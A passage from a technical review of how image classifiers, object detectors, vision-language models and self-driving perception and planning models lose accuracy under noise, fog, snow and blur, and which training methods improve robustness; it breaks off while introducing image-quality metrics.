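A model can look robust on the second test, MMMU-Pro, simply because the test's university-level questions depend less on the picture. Seeing the picture raised scores by only 7 to 17 points. The smallest Qwen model did slightly better on average with corrupted pictures than with clean ones, but it gained so little from the clean pictures that this result is almost no evidence of how well it handles corruption.

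Model size was a poor predictor of robustness. The largest InternVL model, with 14 billion parameters, lost 9.5 points under its worst low-severity corruption, while a 4-billion-parameter Molmo2 model lost 7.4.

### Object detectors

The first large benchmark for object detectors showed heavy losses. Michaelis and colleagues averaged each detector's precision score over all 15 corruptions and five levels, then divided the result by its score on clean pictures. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, gave these results:

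| Dataset | Clean score | Average score under corruption | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

The PASCAL result is not fully comparable with the other two, because its score counts any box with an overlap of at least 0.5, while the COCO and Cityscapes scores also average over stricter thresholds. COCO and Cityscapes use the same score and have almost the same clean result, so the drop from 50% on COCO to 33% on Cityscapes reflects a real difference between everyday photographs and street scenes. Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes.

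They also found that each corruption except blur lowered Faster R-CNN's score by a roughly fixed number of points, regardless of its backbone (the part of a detector that extracts visual features). On COCO, versions with four different backbones had clean scores from 36.3 to 41.3, and each lost about 18 points on average. The share of the clean score they kept rose from 50% to 57% only because the clean scores were higher while the loss stayed the same.

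Detectors with similar scores on clean images can lose different amounts of performance under corruption. In *Corruption Benchmarking*, a results table from the maintainers of the MMDetection object detection library, three detectors score between 40.0 and 40.4 on clean COCO images. Under corruption, one keeps 50% of its clean score and the other two keep 56%. The one that keeps 50% combines the basic backbone with more elaborate later stages, while the other two have stronger backbones.

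More recent detectors still lose a good deal of accuracy in snow. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared several, including YOLO11m, a fast single-stage detector, and DETR, which uses a transformer. Losses in snow ranged from 16% of clear-weather mAP for Faster R-CNN to 24% for DETR. DETR lost 35% in rain and 63% at night, but only 3% in fog, where one of the YOLO models had no measurable loss. Fog ranges from haze to a visibility of a few metres, so the 3% loss depends as much on the density of the fog in the test as on the detector.

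The order is different for drones detecting other drones. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested several YOLO detectors on this task, and synthetic snow caused the largest loss, followed by fog, then rain. Rain and fog together reduced performance less than either did alone. That would be unlikely if the effects were applied at equal strength, so the ranking probably depends on the settings of each effect as well as the type of weather.

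### Bird's-eye-view models for driving

Self-driving software often combines images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings as seen from above. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested 33 such models, 30 of which use only cameras, on the RoboBEV benchmark. They applied eight corruptions at three severity levels to nuScenes, a dataset of drives recorded with six cameras around the car, which produced 866,736 images.

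The main measure is the nuScenes Detection Score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines mAP with errors in the predicted position, size, direction, speed and attributes of objects. RoboBEV reports mCE relative to the DETR3D model, and a resilience rate, which is the share of its clean score that a model keeps. The table shows five of the camera-only models. The scores in the last two columns are the clean score multiplied by the share kept.

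| Model | Clean score | Kept in fog | Kept in snow | Score in fog | Score in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.42 | 93% | 45% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| SRCN3D (VoVNet) | 0.42 | 90% | 59% | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Sparse4D | 0.54 | 71% | 42% | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| SOLOFusion (fusion) | 0.54 | 83% | 26% | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| BEVerse (Swin-T) | 0.47 | 60% | 14% | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Sparse4D scores far higher than DETR3D on clear images but about the same in fog. Their mCE over all eight corruptions is also nearly identical, at 100.01 for Sparse4D and 100.00 for DETR3D. SOLOFusion shows a clearer trade-off, with the best fog score of the five models but a lower snow score than DETR3D.

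In RoboBEV's published breakdown, snow hurt every camera-only detector more than fog did, even though the benchmark's snow settings are lower on the ImageNet-C severity scale. The snow settings match levels 1, 2 and 3, while the fog settings match levels 2, 4 and 5. DETR3D kept 93% of its score in fog that removes between two thirds and three quarters of the contrast. At least for these models, the same ImageNet-C level is evidently not equally difficult across corruptions.

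The RoboBEV benchmark does not include Gaussian noise. In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) added it to RoboBEV's procedure and tested how well LSS, an early bird's-eye-view model, outlined vehicles on the map. Intersection over union was 15.5% with a single noisy frame, and 30.1% when they instead predicted the current map from earlier frames and the car's motion.

### A driving model that plans a path

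In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) at NVIDIA examined whether a car would steer differently, which detection scores do not show. They used Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that takes camera images and the car's recent movement as input. The model plans a path of 64 points over the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking.

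Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, first with clean images and then with eight perturbations, for 15,968 perturbed runs. The perturbations were four strengths of Gaussian noise, two of fog, one darker image and one brighter. The noise values σ, converted from a pixel scale of 0 to 255 to a scale of 0 to 1, are about 0.04, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.27. The mildest is therefore half as strong as level 1 in ImageNet-C, and the heaviest is just above level 4. They equate their light fog with a visibility of roughly 500 metres and their heavy fog with roughly 100 metres.

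Path error is the average distance between the planned points and the route the car took. The study also measured how far each path planned with perturbed images was from the one planned with clean images.

| Perturbation | Mean path error | Paths that moved by more than 5 m | Explanations that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 2.01 m | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 2.07 m | 48.5% | 35.0% |
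| Noise, σ = 50 | 2.16 m | 61.0% | 45.4% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 2.30 m | 70.6% | 52.7% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 47.3% | 33.8% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 51.7% | 39.0% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 34.7% | 31.9% |

The model's mean error rises only slightly, by 30 centimetres even under the heaviest noise. For comparison, a simple rule that the car continues straight ahead at its current speed has an error of 6.32 metres. But a small rise in the mean can still include dangerous errors on a few paths. If noise made 5% of the paths 6 metres worse and left the rest unchanged, the mean would also rise by 30 centimetres. A path can also move a long way without its error changing. If it shifts from 2 metres left of the true route to 2 metres right, it has moved by 4 metres, but its error is still 2 metres. Shifts like this could explain how heavy fog moved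 47.3% of the paths past the 5-metre threshold while raising the mean error by only 9 centimetres.

The study calculates the distance between two paths as the square root of the sum of the squared gaps at all 64 points, so a constant gap of 62.5 centimetres is enough to reach the 5-metre threshold. The published averages are consistent with this formula. Paths moved by about 10 metres on average over all perturbed runs by this measure, but the average gap per point cannot exceed the sum of the two mean path errors, about 4.1 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a deviation above 5 metres as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed. That would apply to a sideways gap of 5 metres at one point, but it does not follow from their measure. The 70.6% is therefore the share of plans that changed noticeably, and the share that became dangerous is unknown.

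Some of the change may come from randomness in how the model picks its words rather than from damage to the image. Although the study fixed the random seed, a tiny change in the input can still lead to a different word. Comparing two runs on clean images with different seeds would show how much of the 18.8% under barely visible noise comes from this randomness.

The planned path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the model's explanation changed, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. In one example, the explanation changed from keeping a distance from the car ahead to having nothing critical to attend to under heavy noise, and the new plan was to drive on. Both explanations were worded with equal confidence. Using a changed explanation as an alarm caught 65% of the paths that moved by more than 5 metres and gave a false alarm in 10% of the other runs. This alarm cannot yet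 work in a car because it needs a clean version of the same image for comparison.

Error increased most in scenes with stop signals, by up to 0.36 metres, and in scenes where the car was following another vehicle, by up to 0.34 metres. Following a vehicle was also the task with the lowest error in clean images, at 1.75 metres. As with Sparse4D, strong performance in clear conditions did not prevent a large increase in error under corruption.

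Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tried six standard image-cleanup filters, such as smoothing, but none gave a statistically significant improvement. The filters helped where the path had moved a long way but made things worse in mild cases, which are far more common in practice.

All of these tests used one model and artificial corruptions, and the model's plans were never used to steer a car. In real driving, a small error changes what the cameras record next, so the error can grow. The model also needed 8 to 15 seconds per planning step on a data-centre processor, so the tested version could not drive in real time.

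### How scores fall as corruption gets stronger

Priyadershi and Frtunikj estimate from four noise levels that, as a rule of thumb, path error grows by about 5 centimetres for every 10-unit increase in σ. A straight line fits the four averages closely, with an R² of 0.957, where 1 is a perfect fit. But four points are a weak test of a line, which has two adjustable numbers, and they acknowledge that four levels are limited evidence.

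The error also rises by more at each of the three steps from σ = 10 to σ = 70, first by 6 centimetres, then 9, then 14. The line predicts an error of 1.94 metres at zero noise, while the measured error was 2.00 metres. Both facts suggest that the model tolerates a little noise and then deteriorates at an increasing rate, so the line would probably underestimate the error beyond σ = 70.

When Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes, its score fell most steeply in the thinnest fog. It scored 36.4 in clear images, 30.2 at an extinction coefficient of 0.005 per metre, 25.1 at 0.01 and 18.7 at 0.02. The score fell 6.2 points over the first 0.005, 5.1 over the next, and about 3.2 for each further 0.005 up to 0.02. An operating limit set at the point where performance starts to drop would therefore exclude almost all fog.

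Plotting results against severity level can be misleading because the levels are not evenly spaced. In ImageNet-C, the standard deviation σ of the Gaussian noise rises by 0.04 between levels 1 and 2 but by 0.12 between levels 4 and 5. A network whose error grew linearly with σ would therefore appear to get worse at an increasing rate.

In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) raised the strength of each effect on 100 images from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5%, rather than using fixed levels. They recorded the strength at which the label of a detector's best-recognised object first changed or its detected position moved too far. In fog, the average was 59% for YOLOv5s, 61% for YOLOv11s and 70% for Faster R-CNN. In snow, YOLOv5s failed at 19% and YOLOv11s at 15%.

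The detectors' confidence fell smoothly as the fog thickened. In snow it dropped sharply within the first 2.5% and then partly recovered as the effect got stronger. All the detectors showed the same dip, so Pettersen and Zhu attribute it to the snow program, which evidently does not add snow gradually. The low figures for snow may therefore reflect a flaw in the simulation more than a weakness in the detectors.

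They also suggest that Faster R-CNN becomes unsafe above 70% fog. This threshold is an average, so the detector must fail on many pictures with less fog. For Detectron2, which was also tested, the fog level at first failure had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across pictures. The same level of fog can be harmless or disabling depending on the content of the scene.

### Small and distant objects

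Much of that variation probably comes from the size of the objects and how clearly they stand out. The largest loss is in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), where the targets were drones, usually small and seen against a plain background. YOLOv5m's mAP fell from 0.956 in clear images to 0.229 in moderate synthetic fog and 0.048 in the heaviest fog. In an earlier study of the same detector, torrential synthetic rain only halved its score.

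The paper contrasts this with WARLearn, a detector trained for fog, whose results on ordinary street objects stayed stable over a similar range of fog strengths. The paper suggests that the difference arises because fog wipes out what little contrast a drone has against the sky. The difference in training could instead explain it, since detectors trained only on clean pictures are more sensitive to the amount of fog. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), all three drone detectors had lower and less stable scores when trained only on clean pictures than when trained with fog.

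Corruption also makes detectors place bounding boxes less accurately. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, all weather effects caused larger losses when the score was averaged over overlap thresholds up to 0.95 than when an overlap of 0.5 was enough. This affects small objects most, because a three-pixel error shifts a 10-pixel-wide box by almost a third of its width, but a 100-pixel-wide box by only 3%. A detector may therefore still detect a distant pedestrian but put the box in the wrong place.

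The evidence that detectors miss distant objects first is mostly indirect, because few of these studies report scores by distance. The fog in Cityscapes-C does not vary with distance, so any extra loss on distant cars there must come from their small size in the picture or from details such as their original contrast. In Foggy Cityscapes, distant cars also lose more contrast than near ones. An average over all the cars would hide how early detectors start to miss the distant ones, which the system needs to detect in time to brake at motorway speed.

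## Why do some corruptions hurt more, and what does training change?

The corruption errors in the previous section are relative to AlexNet's, so they do not rank the corruptions by difficulty. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) lists AlexNet's own error for every corruption in ImageNet-C. Multiplying that error by ResNet-50's corruption error gives ResNet-50's average error over the five severity levels, which is about 73% for glass blur, 71% for Gaussian noise, 67% for snow, 62% for frost and 54% for fog, compared with 24% on clean pictures.

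That order partly reflects the settings Hendrycks and Dietterich chose, since stronger fog would have produced a higher figure. But the settings cannot explain why one change in training makes the same network far better on noise and worse in fog. To explain that, researchers have looked at how fine a pattern each corruption disturbs, whether networks rely more on texture than on shape, and the statistics that many networks store about their training images.

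### Spatial frequency

The Fourier transform breaks an image down into a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern is a set of soft stripes that run from light to dark and back at a fixed spacing and angle, and its spatial frequency is the number of times the stripes repeat across the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, the coarsest stripes repeat once, and the finest alternate from one pixel to the next and repeat 112 times. Low frequencies represent broad areas of light and dark, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies represent fine detail such as fur, foliage and small lettering.

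Photographs have much more contrast at low frequencies than at high ones. Gaussian noise adds about the same amount at every frequency, because each pixel gets a separate random number. The noise therefore hides fine detail, such as a van's number plate, but leaves broad patterns, such as the van itself, almost intact. At level 5, ignoring clipping, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.38 for a single pixel but only about 0.04 when averaged over a block of 10 by 10 pixels.

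Fog is a low-frequency corruption in the sense that most of the change it makes to an image is in the broad patterns. In the ImageNet-C formula, a pixel changes by (1 − *t*)(*P* − *x*), where *x* is the scene's value, *P* is the cloud's value and 1 − *t* is the fog's share. Both the cloud and the scene have most of their contrast at low frequencies, so the change does too. Fog also weakens fine detail, because it reduces the scene's contrast by the same factor at every frequency.

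Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured these patterns by subtracting clean images from their corrupted versions. They also filtered the coarse patterns out of ImageNet images. A network could still classify half of the filtered images correctly, although they looked nearly blank to people. When the researchers added single wave patterns to test images, a normally trained network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

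### Training with noise

In their main experiment, they added Gaussian noise to the training pictures, with a strength σ drawn at random between 0 and 0.4 for ImageNet. In separate runs, they filtered out either fine or coarse patterns before the pictures reached the network. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet pictures, averaged over the five severity levels. AutoAugment, in the last row, is a learned mixture of image changes such as rotations and colour shifts.

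| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Fog | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.2% | 44.9% | 41.9% | 57.2% | 44.5% |
| With Gaussian noise | 74.3% | 69.6% | 52.2% | 47.4% | 35.8% |
| Fine patterns filtered out | 70.8% | 49.0% | 60.0% | 40.3% | 34.7% |
| Coarsest patterns filtered out | 75.0% | 39.8% | 34.6% | 64.6% | 49.1% |
| AutoAugment | 77.3% | 58.0% | 50.7% | 65.3% | 56.6% |

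Training with noise raised accuracy by 25 points on noise and 10 on glass blur, and lowered it by 10 in fog and 9 under reduced contrast. The gain on noise is unsurprising because the training noise covered the whole range of the test noise, which ends at 0.38. According to Yin and colleagues, noise training makes a network rely on coarse patterns instead of fine detail, and fog and reduced contrast disturb coarse patterns most. The filter results are consistent with this explanation. Removing fine patterns helped and hurt the same corruptions as noise training did, and removing the coarsest ones had the opposite effect. These accuracies are higher than those from the saved ImageNet-C files, at least partly because Yin and colleagues generated the images without JPEG compression, so the rows are best compared with one another.

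The ImageNet results do not include snow or frost. On CIFAR-10-C, which has small images, training with noise raised accuracy on snow images from 85% to 88%, perhaps because flakes and streaks are fairly fine patterns.

How much training on noise hurts performance in fog depends on the type of noise. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with speckle noise, which is stronger in bright areas. This cut its corruption error on Gaussian noise from 80 to 51 and left its error in fog unchanged at 66. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to fool it, raised the corruption error in fog to 118, which is worse than AlexNet's, and nearly doubled the error on clean pictures.

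Frequency does not fully explain fog's effect on accuracy. Yin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise that had the same average strength as fog at each frequency. If only frequency mattered, this training should have helped with fog, but it lowered accuracy from 74% to 46% in the densest fog and also reduced it at every milder level. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not coarse patterns, which carry most of a photograph's content. It may also matter that their noise was simply added to the picture, whereas fog also reduces the contrast of what lies behind it.

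Networks also differ in which frequencies they are most sensitive to. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured how strongly a network's output responds to small changes at each frequency and found that the response depended on the dataset, training method and architecture. A trade-off found in ResNet-50 on ImageNet may therefore be weaker or absent in a detector trained on street scenes.

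### Texture and shape

A network that depends on fine detail may be recognising texture more than shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these and asked people and networks to choose among 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22% of the time.

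To reduce this reliance, they repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the outlines but makes the texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained only on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. Training a network on both repainted and ordinary pictures, instead of ordinary pictures alone, lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. Its corruption error fell from 80 to 66 on Gaussian noise, 78 to 68 on snow, 89 to 82 on glass blur and 75 to 71 on frost, but only from 66 to 65 on fog.

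Models' reliance on texture explains fairly well why noise and snow reduce accuracy, because both cover surfaces with a false texture while the outline of a large object remains recognisable. It explains little about fog, which in ImageNet-C weakens texture and outline by the same factor.

Blur is harder to explain with this theory. The network trained only on repainted pictures had a corruption error of 89 on defocus blur, much worse than the normal 75, even though blur removes texture first and should therefore do less harm to a network that relies on shape. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings taught the network to depend on sharp edges.

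It is also uncertain whether reliance on shape caused the improvement. The network that relied most on shape had an mCE of 77.3, slightly worse than the normally trained network, although its accuracy on clean pictures was also 16 points lower. The mixed training set may have helped simply because it was more varied. Further training on ordinary pictures raised the mixed network's mCE from 69.3 to 73.8, so a developer who fine-tunes a robust network on clear photographs could lose much of the improvement.

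### Stored statistics and adaptation in use

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a steady range. For each feature, such as the strength of a certain kind of edge, the layer subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ:

$$z'=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The layer estimates both values from the training pictures and normally keeps them fixed after training. If those pictures were clear, the values may not fit a foggy picture.

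Suppose an edge feature has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on clear pictures, and the outline of a lorry produces a value of 8. The layer turns this into +2, or two standard deviations above the mean. In fog that cuts contrast to a quarter, the same outline produces 2, which the layer turns into −1, the value of a weaker-than-average edge in a clear picture. Over a set of equally foggy pictures, the feature's mean would be 1 and its standard deviation 0.5. If the layer used those values instead, it would turn the outline into +2 again.

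Schneider and colleagues made this correction by recalculating the statistics from the corrupted test images, without using their labels or changing anything else in the network. This lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2, and the error fell on all 15 corruptions. The table gives the averages for three groups. The weather group consists of snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.

| Corruptions | Error with stored statistics | Error with new statistics | Share of the extra errors removed |
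|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 73.3% | 58.4% | 30% |
| Weather | 53.9% | 43.8% | 33% |
| Blur | 64.9% | 55.7% | 22% |

The last column compares the improvement with the increase over the clean error of 23.9%. Schneider and colleagues conclude that shifted statistics can explain most of the loss, because the error closely tracks the size of the shift. But correcting the statistics removed no more than a third of the extra errors in these groups. The correction can restore the scale of a weakened edge but cannot distinguish an edge from random noise of similar strength.

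Networks without batch normalisation are also vulnerable to corruptions. Schneider and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-50 without it, and both had an mCE of about 72, which is better than the uncorrected original but much worse than the corrected one. The features probably shift in these networks too, but there is no stored mean that an engineer could update.

Recalculating the statistics is the simplest form of test-time adaptation, in which a network adjusts itself to the pictures it meets in use. It does not need a large sample. With few pictures, Schneider and colleagues combined the old and new means as follows, and treated the variances in the same way:

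$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

Here *n* is the number of new pictures and *N* sets how much weight the training statistics get. With *N* = 16, a single new picture gets a weight of about 6%, yet it still lowered the mCE to 71.4. Eight pictures lowered it to 65.0, and using more than 32 to 64 brought little further improvement.

However, the pictures must share the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and levels together, the error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A car in steady fog meets this condition, but one passing through patches of fog may not. They also advise shuffling the test pictures so that a run of similar objects does not distort the statistics, which is difficult for a car because consecutive frames show the same street.

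The method also did little for networks already pretrained on very large image sets. One network pretrained on Instagram photographs had an mCE of 51.7 before adaptation and 51.6 after, and a larger one got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. The adaptation methods tested in *NEO* (2025) brought similarly modest gains on glass blur and snow.

### Cleaning the picture first

An engineer can also leave the network unchanged and try to remove the fog or noise before recognition. The crudest way to remove noise is to filter out fine patterns, as in the third row of the training table. This raised accuracy by 18 points on glass blur but only 4 on noise, and it lowered accuracy by 17 points in fog and 5 on clean pictures, even though the network had trained with the filter. A car would need to switch such a filter on and off as conditions change.

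Removing fog means running the optical model backwards. If *t* is the scene's share of the light and *A* the brightness of the fog, the clear picture is

$$R=\frac{I-A(1-t)}{t}$$

Dividing by *t* restores the contrast, but it also amplifies the noise. At an extinction coefficient of 0.02 per metre, an object 100 metres away has a *t* of about 0.135, so the correction multiplies the camera's noise by 7.4. A barely visible σ of 0.01 becomes 0.074, almost as strong as level 1 noise in ImageNet-C. Fog-removal software also has to estimate *t*, and therefore the distance, from the foggy picture. Fog removal may still help a network that tolerates noise better than low contrast, but it cannot recover detail that was weaker than the noise.

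### Mixed augmentations

Data augmentation means altering the training pictures at random so that the network learns from more variety. To avoid training on the test corruptions, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, combined simple operations that are not in ImageNet-C. For each training picture, the program does the following:

1. It makes three altered copies, applying between one and three random operations to each, such as rotating the picture, shifting it sideways or reducing the number of brightness steps.
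2. It blends the three copies using random weights.
3. It blends the result with the original picture, again in a random proportion.
4. It repeats the whole process to produce a second mixed version.

Blending with the original prevents the picture from becoming unrecognisable. The network then learns to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\,p_{1};\,p_{2})$$

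The first term penalises wrong answers on the original picture. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, weighted by λ. It is zero when the network gives the same probabilities for the original and both mixed versions, and grows as those probabilities move apart. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix reduced the average error of one network from 27.5% to 10.9%.

The table gives ImageNet-C corruption errors from *The Many Faces of Robustness* for several training methods. DeepAugment, another augmentation method, deliberately scrambles the internal numbers of an image-processing network and passes each training picture through it.

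| Network and training | mCE | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Snow | Frost | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 76.7 | 80 | 89 | 78 | 75 | 66 |
| with speckle noise | 68.3 | 51 | 83 | 76 | 71 | 66 |
| with AugMix | 65.3 | 67 | 79 | 69 | 68 | 65 |
| with DeepAugment | 60.4 | 49 | 73 | 64 | 60 | 58 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 46 | 64 | 58 | 57 | 54 |
| with a larger pretraining set (ImageNet-21K) | 65.8 | 61 | 84 | 69 | 71 | 61 |
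| ResNeXt-101, normal | 66.7 | 68 | 79 | 69 | 66 | 60 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 36 | 55 | 48 | 48 | 47 |
| with Instagram pretraining (about 1,000 times the data) | 51.7 | 49 | 72 | 53 | 51 | 42 |

AugMix lowered ResNet-50's corruption error by 14 points under reduced contrast, 13 on noise, 10 on glass blur, 9 in snow and 7 in frost, but by only 1 in fog. If fog were difficult only because it reduces contrast, AugMix should have helped much more there. The cloud pattern that the ImageNet-C program adds may therefore cause much of the difficulty, and real fog is usually more even.

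### When augmentations resemble the test

AugMix leaves out every operation used in ImageNet-C, but a training operation can still resemble a test corruption. Blending several sideways-shifted copies of a picture, for example, produces something very like motion blur. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested whether this resemblance matters, using CIFAR-10. Networks trained with blended shifts, rotations or slants did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean pictures, while those trained with colour changes did not improve.

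They then measured the resemblance. A network turns each picture into a list of features, and the average change in those features when a program alters the pictures describes the alteration. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is the gap between the corruption's average change and that of the closest of 100,000 random samples from the method:

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

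Here *f* is the average change in features, *A* is the set of sampled augmentations, and the second term averages over random versions of the corruption. The formula uses the closest sample because a network can learn from rare examples. In one test, training pictures contained either impulse noise (random black and white dots) or motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the pictures had this noise.

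Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, error tended to be lower when the training operations were closer to the corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Fog was a partial exception, since AutoAugment's distance from fog did not predict its error there. The researchers also found that glass blur behaved more like noise than like blur, probably because it scrambles pixels, which would explain why noise training helps with it.

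If training augmentations help because they resemble the test corruptions, the improvement should shrink on corruptions that look different. ImageNet-C̄, written with a bar over the C, is a benchmark for testing this. It contains the 10 corruptions least similar to ImageNet-C out of 30 newly built ones. The 10 include checkerboards, sparkles and several cloud-like kinds of noise. Their strengths were set so that a normally trained ResNet-50 had about the same error on both benchmarks.

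| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Repainted pictures | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
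| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images. It performs as well as AugMix on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions it keeps about an eighth of its improvement, while AugMix keeps 60%.

The improvement also varied widely among the new corruptions, which the averages don't show. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on fine-grained blue noise from 69% to 35%. They cut the error on plasma and Perlin noise, which look more like clouds, by less than 4 percentage points. These two are closer to fog than most of the other new corruptions, and the small gain on them fits the frequency account.

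Mintun and colleagues found that AugMix and DeepAugment still beat normal training on the new benchmark, and that adding operations that do not resemble a corruption usually does little harm as long as one that does is also present. They recommend training with broad mixtures of augmentations and using a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich provide for adjusting a model are too similar to the 15 in the main test to serve this purpose. One of the four, speckle noise, is so similar to Gaussian noise that training on it greatly improved the score on Gaussian noise.

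An experiment by Yin and colleagues also suggests that few other corruptions in the benchmark closely resemble fog. They trained on every available corruption in CIFAR-10-C except one, then tested on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 57% to 85% on glass blur but only from 90.0% to 90.6% on fog. Fog had less room for improvement, but accuracy on reduced contrast still rose from 82% to 90%.

### Larger pretraining sets and larger models

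Five models in the same study did not depend mainly on augmentation, and their errors did not consistently increase on the new corruptions. One of them, the network pretrained on Instagram pictures, had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C̄, so its robustness is evidently less specific to one benchmark.

Pretraining and augmentation help with different corruptions. In the ResNeXt-101 rows of the table of training methods, augmentation scores better than Instagram pretraining on noise (36 against 49), glass blur (55 against 72), snow (by 5 points) and frost (by 3 points). Pretraining scores better on fog (42 against 47). Augmentation has the better mCE, so a developer who chose by mCE alone would pick it even for a place where fog is the main hazard.

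Pretraining on a moderately larger dataset has given mixed results. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many pictures as ImageNet, lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 11 points. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, a similar network pretrained on ImageNet-21K scored 92.9, slightly worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 at 91.2. The survey's scores look higher because they take ResNet-18 as 100 instead of AlexNet. A network of the same size that learned to imitate a larger pretrained one scored 86.3. How a network learns from the extra data apparently matters as well as the amount.

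Wang and colleagues also found that robustness improved steadily up to about 100 million parameters and very little beyond that. The ConvNeXt family fits this pattern, with scores (lower is better) of 86.8 at 29 million parameters, 84.4 at 89 million and 83.7 at 198 million. BEiTv2 fits less well, since its score still improved from 80.9 at 87 million parameters to 77.7 at 304 million.

Newer encoders such as DINOv3 (2025) have a far lower error on ImageNet-C than the Instagram network. But DINOv3 differs in data and training method as well as size, and size alone was a poor predictor in Saxena and colleagues' tests of vision-language models (2026). In the *NEO* tests, the larger transformer did much better on both glass blur and snow, but the gap between the two corruptions hardly changed. Scale, with the data and training that usually come with it, can thus make a network much better overall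 without changing which corruptions are hardest.

Very large training sets also bring back the problem of overlap between training and test images. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Instagram pretraining cut the error on drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of objects from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram is full of such pictures, so they may not have been new to the network. Instagram also has many foggy and snowy scenes but few pictures with scrambled pixels, like those glass blur produces. That may be why pretraining lowered ResNeXt-101's corruption error by 18 points on fog and only 7 on glass blur. Training on foggy pictures is useful for a driving system, but a good fog score from such a network is weak evidence of how it would handle a condition missing from its training pictures.

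## What does a severity level from 1 to 5 measure?

A severity level is an index into a table of settings for each type of corruption. Level 4 selects one group of settings for fog and another for Gaussian noise, so a foggy image and a noisy one at that level may not be equally degraded.

For a given corruption, higher levels usually cause larger drops in performance. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four detectors on COCO photographs with a mixture of corruptions, and mAP fell steadily with severity for all four. The same was true of most of the individual corruptions. Researchers have to measure the images directly to find out how far apart the levels are, or whether level 3 is equally strong for two corruptions.

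### Three measures of change

Three image-quality metrics are common, and all of them compare a degraded picture with its clean original. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts the average squared difference between corresponding pixels into decibels (dB), and a higher figure means less damage:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

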